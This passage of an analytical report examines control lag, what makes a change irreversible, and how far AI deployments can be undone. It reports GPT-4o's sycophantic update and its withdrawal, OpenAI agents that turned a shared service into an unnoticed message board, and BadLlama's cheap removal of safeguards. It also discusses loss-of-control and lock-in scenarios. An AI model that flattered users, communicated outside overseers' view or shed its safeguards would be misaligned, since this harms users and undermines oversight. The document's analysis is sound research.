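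Regulators soon extended automatic pauses to shares. From June 2010, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, exchanges stopped trading in a share for five minutes after its price moved sharply. Mistaken trades sometimes triggered these pauses, so in 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. Trading pauses only if the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, from falls of 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%.

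Automatic safeguards can themselves disrupt markets. On 24 August 2015, they delayed the opening of nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds, which left traders unsure what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged and triggered 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) reports that one fund paused 11 times that day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that trading halts in January 2016 made Chinese share prices more volatile.

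A likely reason is the "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt coming rush to sell before it and so bring it on. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive the effect from a market model and find support for it in trading data. Evidence from March 2020, when US trading halted four times as the pandemic spread, suggests otherwise. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded in its *Report* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The WFE, the industry body for exchanges, found that traders held back before the halts. Both groups were judging safeguards that exchanges themselves run. On three of the four days, the index still closed down more than the 7% that had triggered the halt, which is unsurprising because the bad news was real.

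An automatic brake suits a stock exchange because the exchange can see every price as it changes, controls the trading system, and loses little by stopping for a few minutes. An AI company can similarly monitor and stop agents running on its own computers, if it measures the right thing. Nobody has that power over the copies of an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to run.

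### Measuring the gap between capability and control

Many warnings about AI say that capability is growing faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this gap as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences. The second stands for the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrain and interrupt those systems. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens.

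The formula is less exact than it looks because its two terms have no common unit. Suppose someone scores capability as rising from 10 to 20 and control as rising from 5 to 12. The difference has widened from 5 to 8, but the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.7. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the formula as shorthand, and stress that protection may still be sufficient when the gap widens and may already be inadequate when it stays constant. A single total can also hide a serious weakness in one safeguard behind improvements in others.

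Their definition of control lag is easier to apply because it compares two lengths of time. Lag exists when the time between important changes to deployed AI systems is shorter than the time people need to assess and respond to a change. The lag does no harm if existing safeguards cover the new system, or if the company waits for new safeguards before deploying it.

Instead of using scores, *The Two Boundaries* (2026) compares a list of the effects a system can produce with a list of the effects its safeguards cover. An effect on only the first list is ungoverned, such as sending out private data through a web-browsing tool when no rule covers that route. The paper calls a rule against something the system cannot do "theater". This comparison would help someone audit a particular system, but agents keep adding to the first list by combining tools in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did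 when they turned a shared service into a message board. The lists also don't show how much an uncovered effect matters or how fast it spreads.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI systems that act physically, offers the most useful proposal for the delay model. It divides the lag into an observational part (how long reports take), an institutional part (how long authorities take to respond) and a distributive part (how long people who lose out wait for help). It proposes measuring each part and setting triggers for some responses in advance. These measurements would supply *T*, but someone would still have to find *a*, the rate at which the harm grows.

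### Objections to the models

That rate is the most contestable part of the application to AI. METR's four-month doubling time describes the length of tasks that agents can complete, and long tasks are not harmful in themselves. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the immediate danger depends on how much control AI systems have over critical infrastructure, not on how intelligent they are. Forecasters also disagree about how quickly capability affects the world, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption will delay most of those effects.

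The objection is correct, and it means that the calculation should use the growth of a particular harm, or of something close to it. The results differ enormously:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Longest delay for a proportional correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the main OpenAI message board, July 2026 | about 1 day | under 2 days |
| Length of tasks agents can manage, recent trend | 4 months | 5.8 months |
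| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Electricity use of all data centres, 2025 | 4.4 years | 6.4 years |

The first row is a rough estimate from METR's counts, which rose from just over 50 agents around 8 July to about 1,200 by 13 July. OpenAI took eleven days to detect the activity, far longer than the limit. The electricity figures assume that growth continues at its 2025 rate.

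All these quantities will eventually stop growing. The number of agents on the message board, for example, could not exceed the number OpenAI was running. The paper on control and knowledge boundaries argues that even a superintelligent system could learn about the physical world only as fast as it could carry out experiments. In the delay model, an uncontrollable quantity that would otherwise grow forever may instead stay at its ceiling or swing below it. People can ignore the problem if the ceiling is low enough, but they rarely know in advance where it is. The paper acknowledges that events could still move quickly in digital settings, where tests are fast, and that its proposed safeguards could not stop a system that got around them and acted before anyone responded. Faster growth can also do more harm even when the ceiling is the same. In Levy Yeyati's simulation, adoption always levels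 off at the same point, but the faster path pushes many more people out of work.

Society also has many responders, with very different delays. A monitoring program may act within seconds, a company within weeks and a parliament after years. In the first model, if quick responders remove half of the growth as it occurs, the rest grows half as fast and slower responders have twice as long to act, or 11.5 months instead of 5.8 at a four-month doubling time. For a law that takes three years to deal with the rest, quick responders would have to remove about 84% of the growth. So a slow institution can be useful if faster ones remove most of the growth. But responders can also interfere with one another, either by all correcting the same problem at full strength or by each waiting for the others to act. Companies that compete to release AI sooner add to the growth while governments are trying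 to slow it.

The choice of measure is a harder problem. AI capability has been growing exponentially on METR's time-horizon measure, but linearly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at about 14 points a year with no fixed doubling time. The two describe much the same progress, yet the delay limit applies only to the first. Changing the scale could make the index exponential or the time horizon linear, so no calculation from either can prove that AI as a whole has become uncontrollable. The limit has a clear meaning only for things people can count and act to reduce, such as hacked computers, stolen money or workers waiting for retraining.

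### At current speeds

At today's speeds, the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable growth matters for harms that people can count. A law that takes three years can keep up on its own only with something that takes more than about 25 months to double. Total data-centre electricity use grows slowly enough, but its fastest-growing part does not. If a harm grew as fast as the length of tasks agents can manage, a company that responded within 90 days could contain it, but a law that took three years would need an accurate forecast or a lot of help from faster responders.

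OpenAI's first response in 2026 came 54 days after an agent left the first message. A harm that doubled every four months would have grown by a little over a third in that time, so the response would have been quick enough. For agents that doubled in number every day or so, only a brake set beforehand could have been fast enough. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next one would slow the growth instead of speeding up the response.

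These limits assume a constant doubling time. If the doubling time for such a harm fell from four months to three, the longest tolerable delay would fall from 5.8 months to 4.3. An agency that reliably responded in five months would then be too slow, even though it was responding as quickly as before.

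## What it means for a change to be irreversible

A late response does lasting harm only if people cannot undo what happened while they waited. The argument's second premise is that some of AI's effects are irreversible, but writers often use that word without saying what they mean. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 scientific articles that relied on the word or its opposite and found that about three quarters never defined it.

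### Impossible, too costly or too slow

In the strictest sense, a change is irreversible if no amount of money or time could undo it. Death is irreversible in this sense, and so is burning the only copy of a letter.

People could undo many other changes, but doing so would be too expensive. A city could turn a suburb back into farmland by buying out thousands of households, tearing up the roads and bringing in new soil, but no city is likely to do so. Buhr and colleagues point out that calling such a change irreversible can amount to a decision about what is worth paying for.

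Reversal can also be too slow to help the people affected by the change, even if it costs nothing. According to *Ten facts about land systems for sustainability*, the soil carbon and mix of species in a regrown forest may take centuries to recover, which is longer than anyone who relied on the old forest will live.

Finally, people may be able to reverse a decision but not its consequences. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams in England, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. It dropped the adjusted grades within days, but *After Harm* (2025) reports that students and teachers still felt a sense of injustice. *Reversible experiments*, a paper on nuclear waste, calls a technology reversible only if people can both stop it and undo its undesirable consequences. It concludes that burying highly radioactive waste deep underground fails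 this test.

### Irreversible for whom?

Except in the strictest sense, whether a change is irreversible depends on who is trying to undo it, what resources they have and how long they can wait. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, call a change irreversible for a particular party if its effects will probably last for the party's lifetime, the party cannot acquire the means to undo them, and the change destroys something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable. They also include changes that create something lasting, such as nuclear waste.

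The paper's main example is Tanzania's 99-year leases of land to foreign investors. The country will get the land back, but the farmers who used it will not. Similarly, a government can repeal a law, but the people who suffer under it cannot.

More changes are therefore irreversible for the poor than for the rich. One irreversible loss can also use up the resources people would need to recover from the next. This connects the second and third premises of the argument about AI, because the weaker a society's capacity to respond, the more of AI's effects will be irreversible for it.

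The time horizon matters just as much. The IPCC's 2013 assessment defined a state as irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the change took to happen. Its next assessment instead compared recovery time with the time scale of interest. A fishery that collapses in five years and needs 40 to recover has changed irreversibly by the 2013 definition. By the later one, the collapse is irreversible for a fisherman with ten years left to work but reversible for a government planning for the next century. *Expanding invasive species impact assessments to the ecosystem level with EEICAT*, a paper on rating the harm done by invasive species, allows ten years or three generations for natural recovery, whichever is longer, which works out to ten years for mice and about 75 for elephants.

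A workable definition for decisions about AI is that a change is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or if undoing it would take more money, effort or time than anyone will give. Anyone who calls a change irreversible should say which of these they mean and for whom it is irreversible.

### Is every act irreversible?

One objection is that this definition excludes nothing, because time never runs backward. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. Similarly, divorce, even when it is easy, doesn't change the fact that a couple was once married.

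Sunstein replies that whether an act is irreversible depends on how we describe it. Every act is irreversible if we describe it as exactly what happened at that moment. But people who worry about irreversible harm usually care about the state of affairs an act leaves behind. The tennis player cannot get his afternoon back, but he may be able to do the same work tomorrow. Pols and Romijn also reject the opposite extreme, that nothing is irreversible because unlimited time and energy could undo any change.

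In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) separates three senses of the word that writers on precaution tend to conflate: thermodynamic, medical and economic. He asks what each sense applies to and whether it only describes a change or also evaluates it. In thermodynamics, a process is irreversible if it increases total entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder, and every real process does. A freezer can turn a puddle back into ice, but it warms the kitchen, so the world as a whole has not returned to its earlier state. A doctor who calls a coma irreversible means that no treatment will wake the patient, and assumes that being awake is better. An economist calls an investment irreversible if the investor cannot recover the money. Every change is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense, but policy disputes usually concern something closer to the other two.

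By the same reasoning, delaying AI does irreversible harm if patients die waiting for a treatment, but lost time alone does not count as irreversible harm. Sunstein stresses that both sides of a decision often involve irreversible losses. For example, a country that burns less coal to limit climate change may build more nuclear power stations, which carry their own lasting risks.

### Lost options and irreplaceable losses

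Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm may mean one of two things. The first is that a decision closes off options. For example, a company that builds a factory cannot get all its money back, and it gives up the chance to wait for better information. The second is that something unique is lost, such as a species of tiger. People will pay only so much to protect a species, so Sunstein does not claim that its value is infinite, but he argues that money is a different kind of good. As Pols and Romijn put it, bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water, but it is no substitute for the water.

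An irreversible change can close off options or destroy something unique. A company that sinks a billion dollars into a gas-fired power station can lose many options but nothing unique. When the last speaker of a language dies, something unique is lost, even if nobody would ever have learned the language. The difference affects which remedies work. Making companies liable for damage can compensate people who have lost money, but it can protect irreplaceable things only by deterring the damage.

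Irreversibility makes a serious harm worse, but an irreversible loss can still be trivial. Sunstein mentions the loss of a wisdom tooth. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, points out that filling in a local pond may be just as irreversible as losing the Great Barrier Reef, though far less bad. Conversely, a national power cut can cost billions even if engineers restore the supply within two days. Some permanent changes are even welcome, such as the eradication of smallpox.

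### Lock-in, path dependence and hysteresis

Some changes last even though nothing physical prevents people from undoing them. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, which may be small or accidental. Lock-in occurs when a state persists because leaving it has become too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists.

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur showed how path dependence can lead to lock-in. Suppose that users arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, in each case by an amount *g*. But each technology also becomes more valuable, by an amount *r*, with every person who already uses it. Economists call this increasing returns. Someone who prefers B will nevertheless choose A once

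$$n_A - n_B > \frac{g}{r}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of existing users. If *g* is $100 and *r* is $1, a lead of 101 users is enough. From then on everyone chooses A, so the lead keeps growing. Sooner or later chance gives one technology such a lead, and it need not be the one that would have become better with wide use. Reversal also becomes more expensive with time. When A is 1,000 users ahead, even a newcomer who prefers B will need a subsidy of more than $900 to choose it.

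The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned this layout because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. He cited US Navy tests in which typists who switched to the rival layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within about ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy tests were badly controlled and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. A government study in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining. They also argued that if an alternative is much better, somebody can usually make money by helping people switch.

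Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weaken the case that the QWERTY keyboard shows markets getting stuck with bad technology. They show that people's continued use of an old technology is not enough to prove harmful lock-in, though they do not refute Arthur's model. Lock-in also depends on who is trying to change. No Swedish driver could safely have switched to the right-hand side of the road alone, but in 1967 the government moved the whole country over in a single day.

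Hysteresis occurs when removing the cause of a change does not restore the earlier state. Perrings and Brock (2009), in *Irreversibility in Economics*, treat it separately from lock-in, as a feature of systems that have more than one stable state. A shallow lake may stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it and then suddenly turn murky. Reducing the fertiliser to its level just before the change is not enough to clear the water, partly because the plants that held the mud in place have died. A simple model is

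$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p - c + x - x^3$$

where *x* is negative when the water is clear and positive when it is murky, *p* is the amount of pollution and *c* is the lake's resistance to it. The clear state disappears when *p* − *c* rises above 0.385, and the murky state disappears when *p* − *c* falls below −0.385.

If *c* is 0.5, the lake turns murky when pollution passes 0.885 and clears only after pollution falls below 0.115. If *c* is 0.2, the lake turns murky at 0.585 and would clear only at −0.185. Pollution cannot be negative, so even ending it would not clear the lake. People would have to do something else, such as replanting it. Buhr and colleagues found that some researchers call both kinds of lake irreversible, while others use the word only for the second. By contrast, blood-lead levels in the United States showed little sign of hysteresis as the country phased out leaded petrol.

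### Permanent loss of humanity's potential

The most extreme irreversible change is an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, uses it for threats of early extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a collapse of civilisation or a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. By these definitions, a war that killed most people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt what was lost.

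Permanent lock-in of values or power is a more disputed case. Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, officials disobeyed or foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that very advanced AI could remove these causes. AI officials would not grow old, digital copies could preserve their instructions without error, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. They concluded that such a regime could last for millions of years or longer.

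Claims about such long periods are very hard to support. If a regime has a constant probability *p* of ending each year, its probability of lasting *N* years is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For an even chance of lasting a million years, *p* must be no more than about one in 1.4 million. We cannot establish from history that a probability is that low. Even if a regime has survived for a century, its yearly chance of ending could, by the usual statistical standard, be as high as 3%, which would give it an even chance of ending within 23 years. An argument for permanence must therefore show that every way of reversing the change is ruled out, including ways nobody has thought of. Human extinction meets that standard, but nobody has yet shown that a lock-in of values would.

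The second premise does not require a change to last forever, however. A dictatorship that lasted 300 years would be irreversible for everyone alive at its start and for their grandchildren. Whether a change lasts forever matters mainly to people who argue that preventing such a regime should take priority over almost everything else because the regime would affect all future generations.

### Grades of loss of control

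People could lose control of an AI system without any such catastrophe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish three grades:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Its cost stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
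- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues rank events by severity and by "persistence", the difficulty of halting the AI system and the harmful process it has started. The lower two grades of their scale concern only how hard it is to stop the harm, not whether it can be reversed. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. If an AI system caused a pandemic that doctors contained after a year, the loss of control would count as bounded even though the deaths could not be reversed.

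The evidence behind the grades is also thin. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios detailed enough for a cost estimate, four of which end in human extinction. They used each estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a very damaging event that is easy to stop.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes another definition, under which operators have lost control if they can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. This is closer to reversibility, but restoring an AI system does not repair the damage it has done. The paper adds that people may lose control gradually, as they come to depend on AI and take less part in decisions. In that case, there may be no single event whose reversibility can be graded.

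### A species, a building and a secret

The last known passenger pigeon died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. At present nobody can reverse an extinction, although some researchers hope to do so by editing the genes of related species. A bird made this way might replace the pigeon in American forests, but it would not satisfy people who valued the original species for its own sake.

The Soviet government blew up Moscow's Cathedral of Christ the Saviour in 1931, and Russia completed a replica in 2000. The demolition was irreversible for most of the people who had worshipped there, because they had no power to rebuild the cathedral and died before the replica was finished. It was always reversible for the state, which could pay to rebuild. The replica gave Moscow back a place of worship and a landmark, but not the original building.

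Once thousands of people have copied a secret, its owner cannot make it secret again. A court can order a newspaper to stop printing it, but cannot make readers forget it. The owner can sometimes still prevent the consequences, which is the opposite of what happened with Ofqual's grades. For example, the owner of a leaked password can change it, which makes the published one useless, but a patient whose medical records leak has nothing to change. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

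## Which AI deployments can be undone

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, though this is harder once people depend on it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back copies that people already have. A deployment can also have effects that outlast the model, such as lost skills, long contracts and new knowledge.

### A bad update withdrawn in five days

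On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the service's default model. OpenAI had adjusted the model's personality to make it feel "more intuitive and effective" (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). Instead, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

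The update had reached everyone by Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

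OpenAI could restore the old model but could not take back the advice the new one had given. Its account does not include the number of people who acted on that advice.

OpenAI's model had passed its tests. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it relied on the users' reactions. It has since promised to block launches over such problems, even when the measurements look good.

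Users' approval was misleading feedback in this case because people tend to enjoy flattery. The full release exposed within days what the small trial had missed. This supports releasing quickly and correcting mistakes afterwards, as long as the developer can return to the old version. It helped that this fault was obvious, since a model that gave slightly worse medical advice might have stayed in use for months.

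### A model people had come to rely on

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

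OpenAI removed GPT-4o a second time on 13 February 2026, after announcing the removal on 29 January, and did not bring it back. By then the company had tried to build the qualities people missed into newer models. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though in a service with hundreds of millions of users that is hundreds of thousands of people.

The protests over GPT-4o give some idea of what its users lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of practical dependence in about 13%, for example from people who had built GPT-4o into their work. About 27% showed emotional attachment. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag from 6,270 accounts and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing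 relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Both studies looked only at people who cared enough to protest, so neither shows how common such dependence was among ordinary users.

OpenAI could have reversed its second removal of GPT-4o as easily as the first. The main difference was that most users had stopped using the model in the six months between the two, and far fewer people depended on it. A transition period can therefore make a withdrawal easier to sustain, though this one did little for users who were still attached to the model. One critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* saw the campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If the critic is right, the models that most need to be withdrawn may also meet the most resistance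 from users.

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, businesses could still use versions of it through the company's application programming interface (API), which lets them build a model into their own software. OpenAI will shut down the last two standard versions in the API on 14 January 2027, along with the copies that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data). It gave three months' notice, although its current policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster change. These versions do not include the one that ChatGPT users had at the end, which OpenAI removed from the API in February 2026. Wu found that OpenAI had never offered a permanent copy of that version.

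Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had tried to build their own replacements. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, describes similar complaints in November from users who think the replacement is worse.

In October 2026, a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights (its trained parameters) as an archive, without the training data or methods. The campaigner compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Publication would protect users from losing the model again, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model or correct its faults in the copies people had made.

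### Published weights

In February 2023, Meta began sharing LLaMA, a language model, with approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted its weights on a file-sharing network. Meta tried to contain the leak by asking websites to remove copies and links, and some complied. This could only make LLaMA slightly harder to find, because people who had downloaded the files kept them. That July, Meta openly published the weights of LLaMA's successor.

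Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it without being monitored. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 by training it a little further. Hosted models can also have protections outside the weights, such as filters and staff who watch for abuse, but a downloaded copy comes without these.

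Defenders of open release point to benefits that also depend on the developer's lack of control. Researchers can examine a model directly and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and a business doesn't have to worry that its supplier will retire the model or raise the price. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the benefits for research and business, especially for people with fewer resources. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models let more people decide what AI may do. They argue that critics should measure marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, books and existing models.

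Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, but this hardly matters for most models because they add little danger. That argument is weaker for a model with new abilities, because testers may not yet know what danger it adds. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Publishing the weights of such a model would risk giving novices that help, with no way to withdraw it.

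A published model can become less dangerous over time. If it is good at finding security flaws, it becomes less useful to attackers as people patch the flaws it can find. But computers keep getting cheaper, so more people can afford to run it. A developer can reduce the risk by hosting a model for some months before publishing it, so that users have time to find faults while the developer can still withdraw the model.

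### Skills after the AI is gone

After a hospital switches off an AI system, its doctors may be less skilled than they were before using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI after they had begun using it. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. Zhou (2025) reviews this design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and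 in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, about a fifth less often. All of them had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

But something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation, an existing trend and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this makes the result more striking. However, Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, though these are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a difference.

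The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, in which Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it proved to be an adenoma.

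| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse once the AI was no longer available. The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors work without AI again. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never lost any skill. AI did not help them find more polyps, perhaps because they paid it little attention, in which case they were unlikely to have become dependent on it.

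The Norwegian study could have missed a small loss, and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase. But a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for the experienced group. Their odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12, while the adjusted odds ratio for adenomas in the Polish study was 0.69. Together, the studies suggest that experienced doctors can recover from a short period of AI use, but they provide little evidence about doctors who have relied on AI for ten years.

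Doctors who train with AI may never learn to reason through a case themselves. IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) summarises a Guardian article by Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a surgeon. They argue that a doctor who has forgotten this skill may relearn it, but one who never learned it may not be able to. Trainees used to struggle to list possible diagnoses, and they remembered the ones they missed. Now a chatbot can supply a nearly complete list at once. The limited evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI later performed better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

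Some old skills may not be worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. AI may similarly be worth more to patients than the skill it displaces. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which AI raised adenoma detection at every level of skill. Other studies in ordinary practice, including one at Zhou's hospital, have found no benefit.

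Even if AI helps, hospitals need doctors who can work without it when it fails. Bajaj and Sakran recommend regular practice on cases without AI, much as US regulators advise pilots to fly by hand occasionally. This would reduce detection only slightly. In a pooled analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If they did one examination in ten without AI, the overall rate would fall by 0.8 percentage points, so they would miss adenomas in about one more patient in every 125. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that 77% of physicians in a US survey were worried about losing skills, so many clinicians would probably welcome such practice.

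A society can also lose a skill because fewer people choose to learn it. Enrolment in US computer science programmes has been falling, and AI may be one reason. But technology companies had already cut hiring after the pandemic boom, and visa rules may matter too, since many graduate students come from abroad. Students may also be responding to predictions about AI that turn out to be wrong. Such a decline can be reversed, but only slowly. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the number of new computer science students at leading US departments fell by about half and did not recover until the early 2010s. Even if enrolment recovered fully in 2027, there would be fewer graduates around 2030, and some of the teaching posts that colleges had cut might not return.

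### Contracts for computing

AI companies reserve computing power years in advance, often before they have the revenue to pay for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

Large computing contracts often require the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the machines, which penalises slowing down. Suppose a company owes $10 billion a year for five years. It earns $8 billion a year now and expects a new model to raise that to $16 billion next year. If it releases the model on time, it has $6 billion left after paying for computing. If safety staff persuade it to wait a year, it is $2 billion short. Waiting costs it $8 billion, even if the staff were right. The chips also lose value even when idle, because better ones keep arriving.

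AI companies that have contracted for computing time still have some room to slow down, so Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far in concluding that investors will not let them. A company can renegotiate a contract, resell computing time it does not need, or delay a new model and use the same computers to serve existing models to more customers. The pressure to keep releasing models is greatest for a company that needs each new one to pay for its last round of commitments, and it grows as the company signs more of them.

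Bankruptcies in the AI industry would undo contracts, but the data centres already built would remain. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, many owners of fibre-optic cables went bankrupt, and others bought the cables cheaply and used them for years. Investors in AI could similarly lose their money and new owners could buy the data centres, perhaps at prices that made AI cheaper to develop.

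### What a model has discovered

Deleting a model does not delete what people have learned from it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that designed possible drugs and normally penalised toxic ones. The researchers reversed the penalty so that the system favoured toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds it predicted would be more poisonous. The researchers pointed out that they could erase the list but not the knowledge of how to make another. They did not synthesise any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would work as weapons.

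People can make some dangerous discoveries harmless by fixing the weaknesses they reveal. Patching the security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found makes software safer, whereas deleting the model would not have removed those flaws. Nobody can change the human nervous system to resist a new nerve agent, although treatments and protective equipment can help.

People can also lose knowledge that they stop using. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building nuclear weapons takes practical skill that designers pass on by working together. If they all stopped, much of that skill would eventually disappear, even though the physics would remain in libraries. This happened on a small scale in the United States, which needed years in the 2000s to relearn how to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank, after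 the experienced staff had left and their records proved inadequate.

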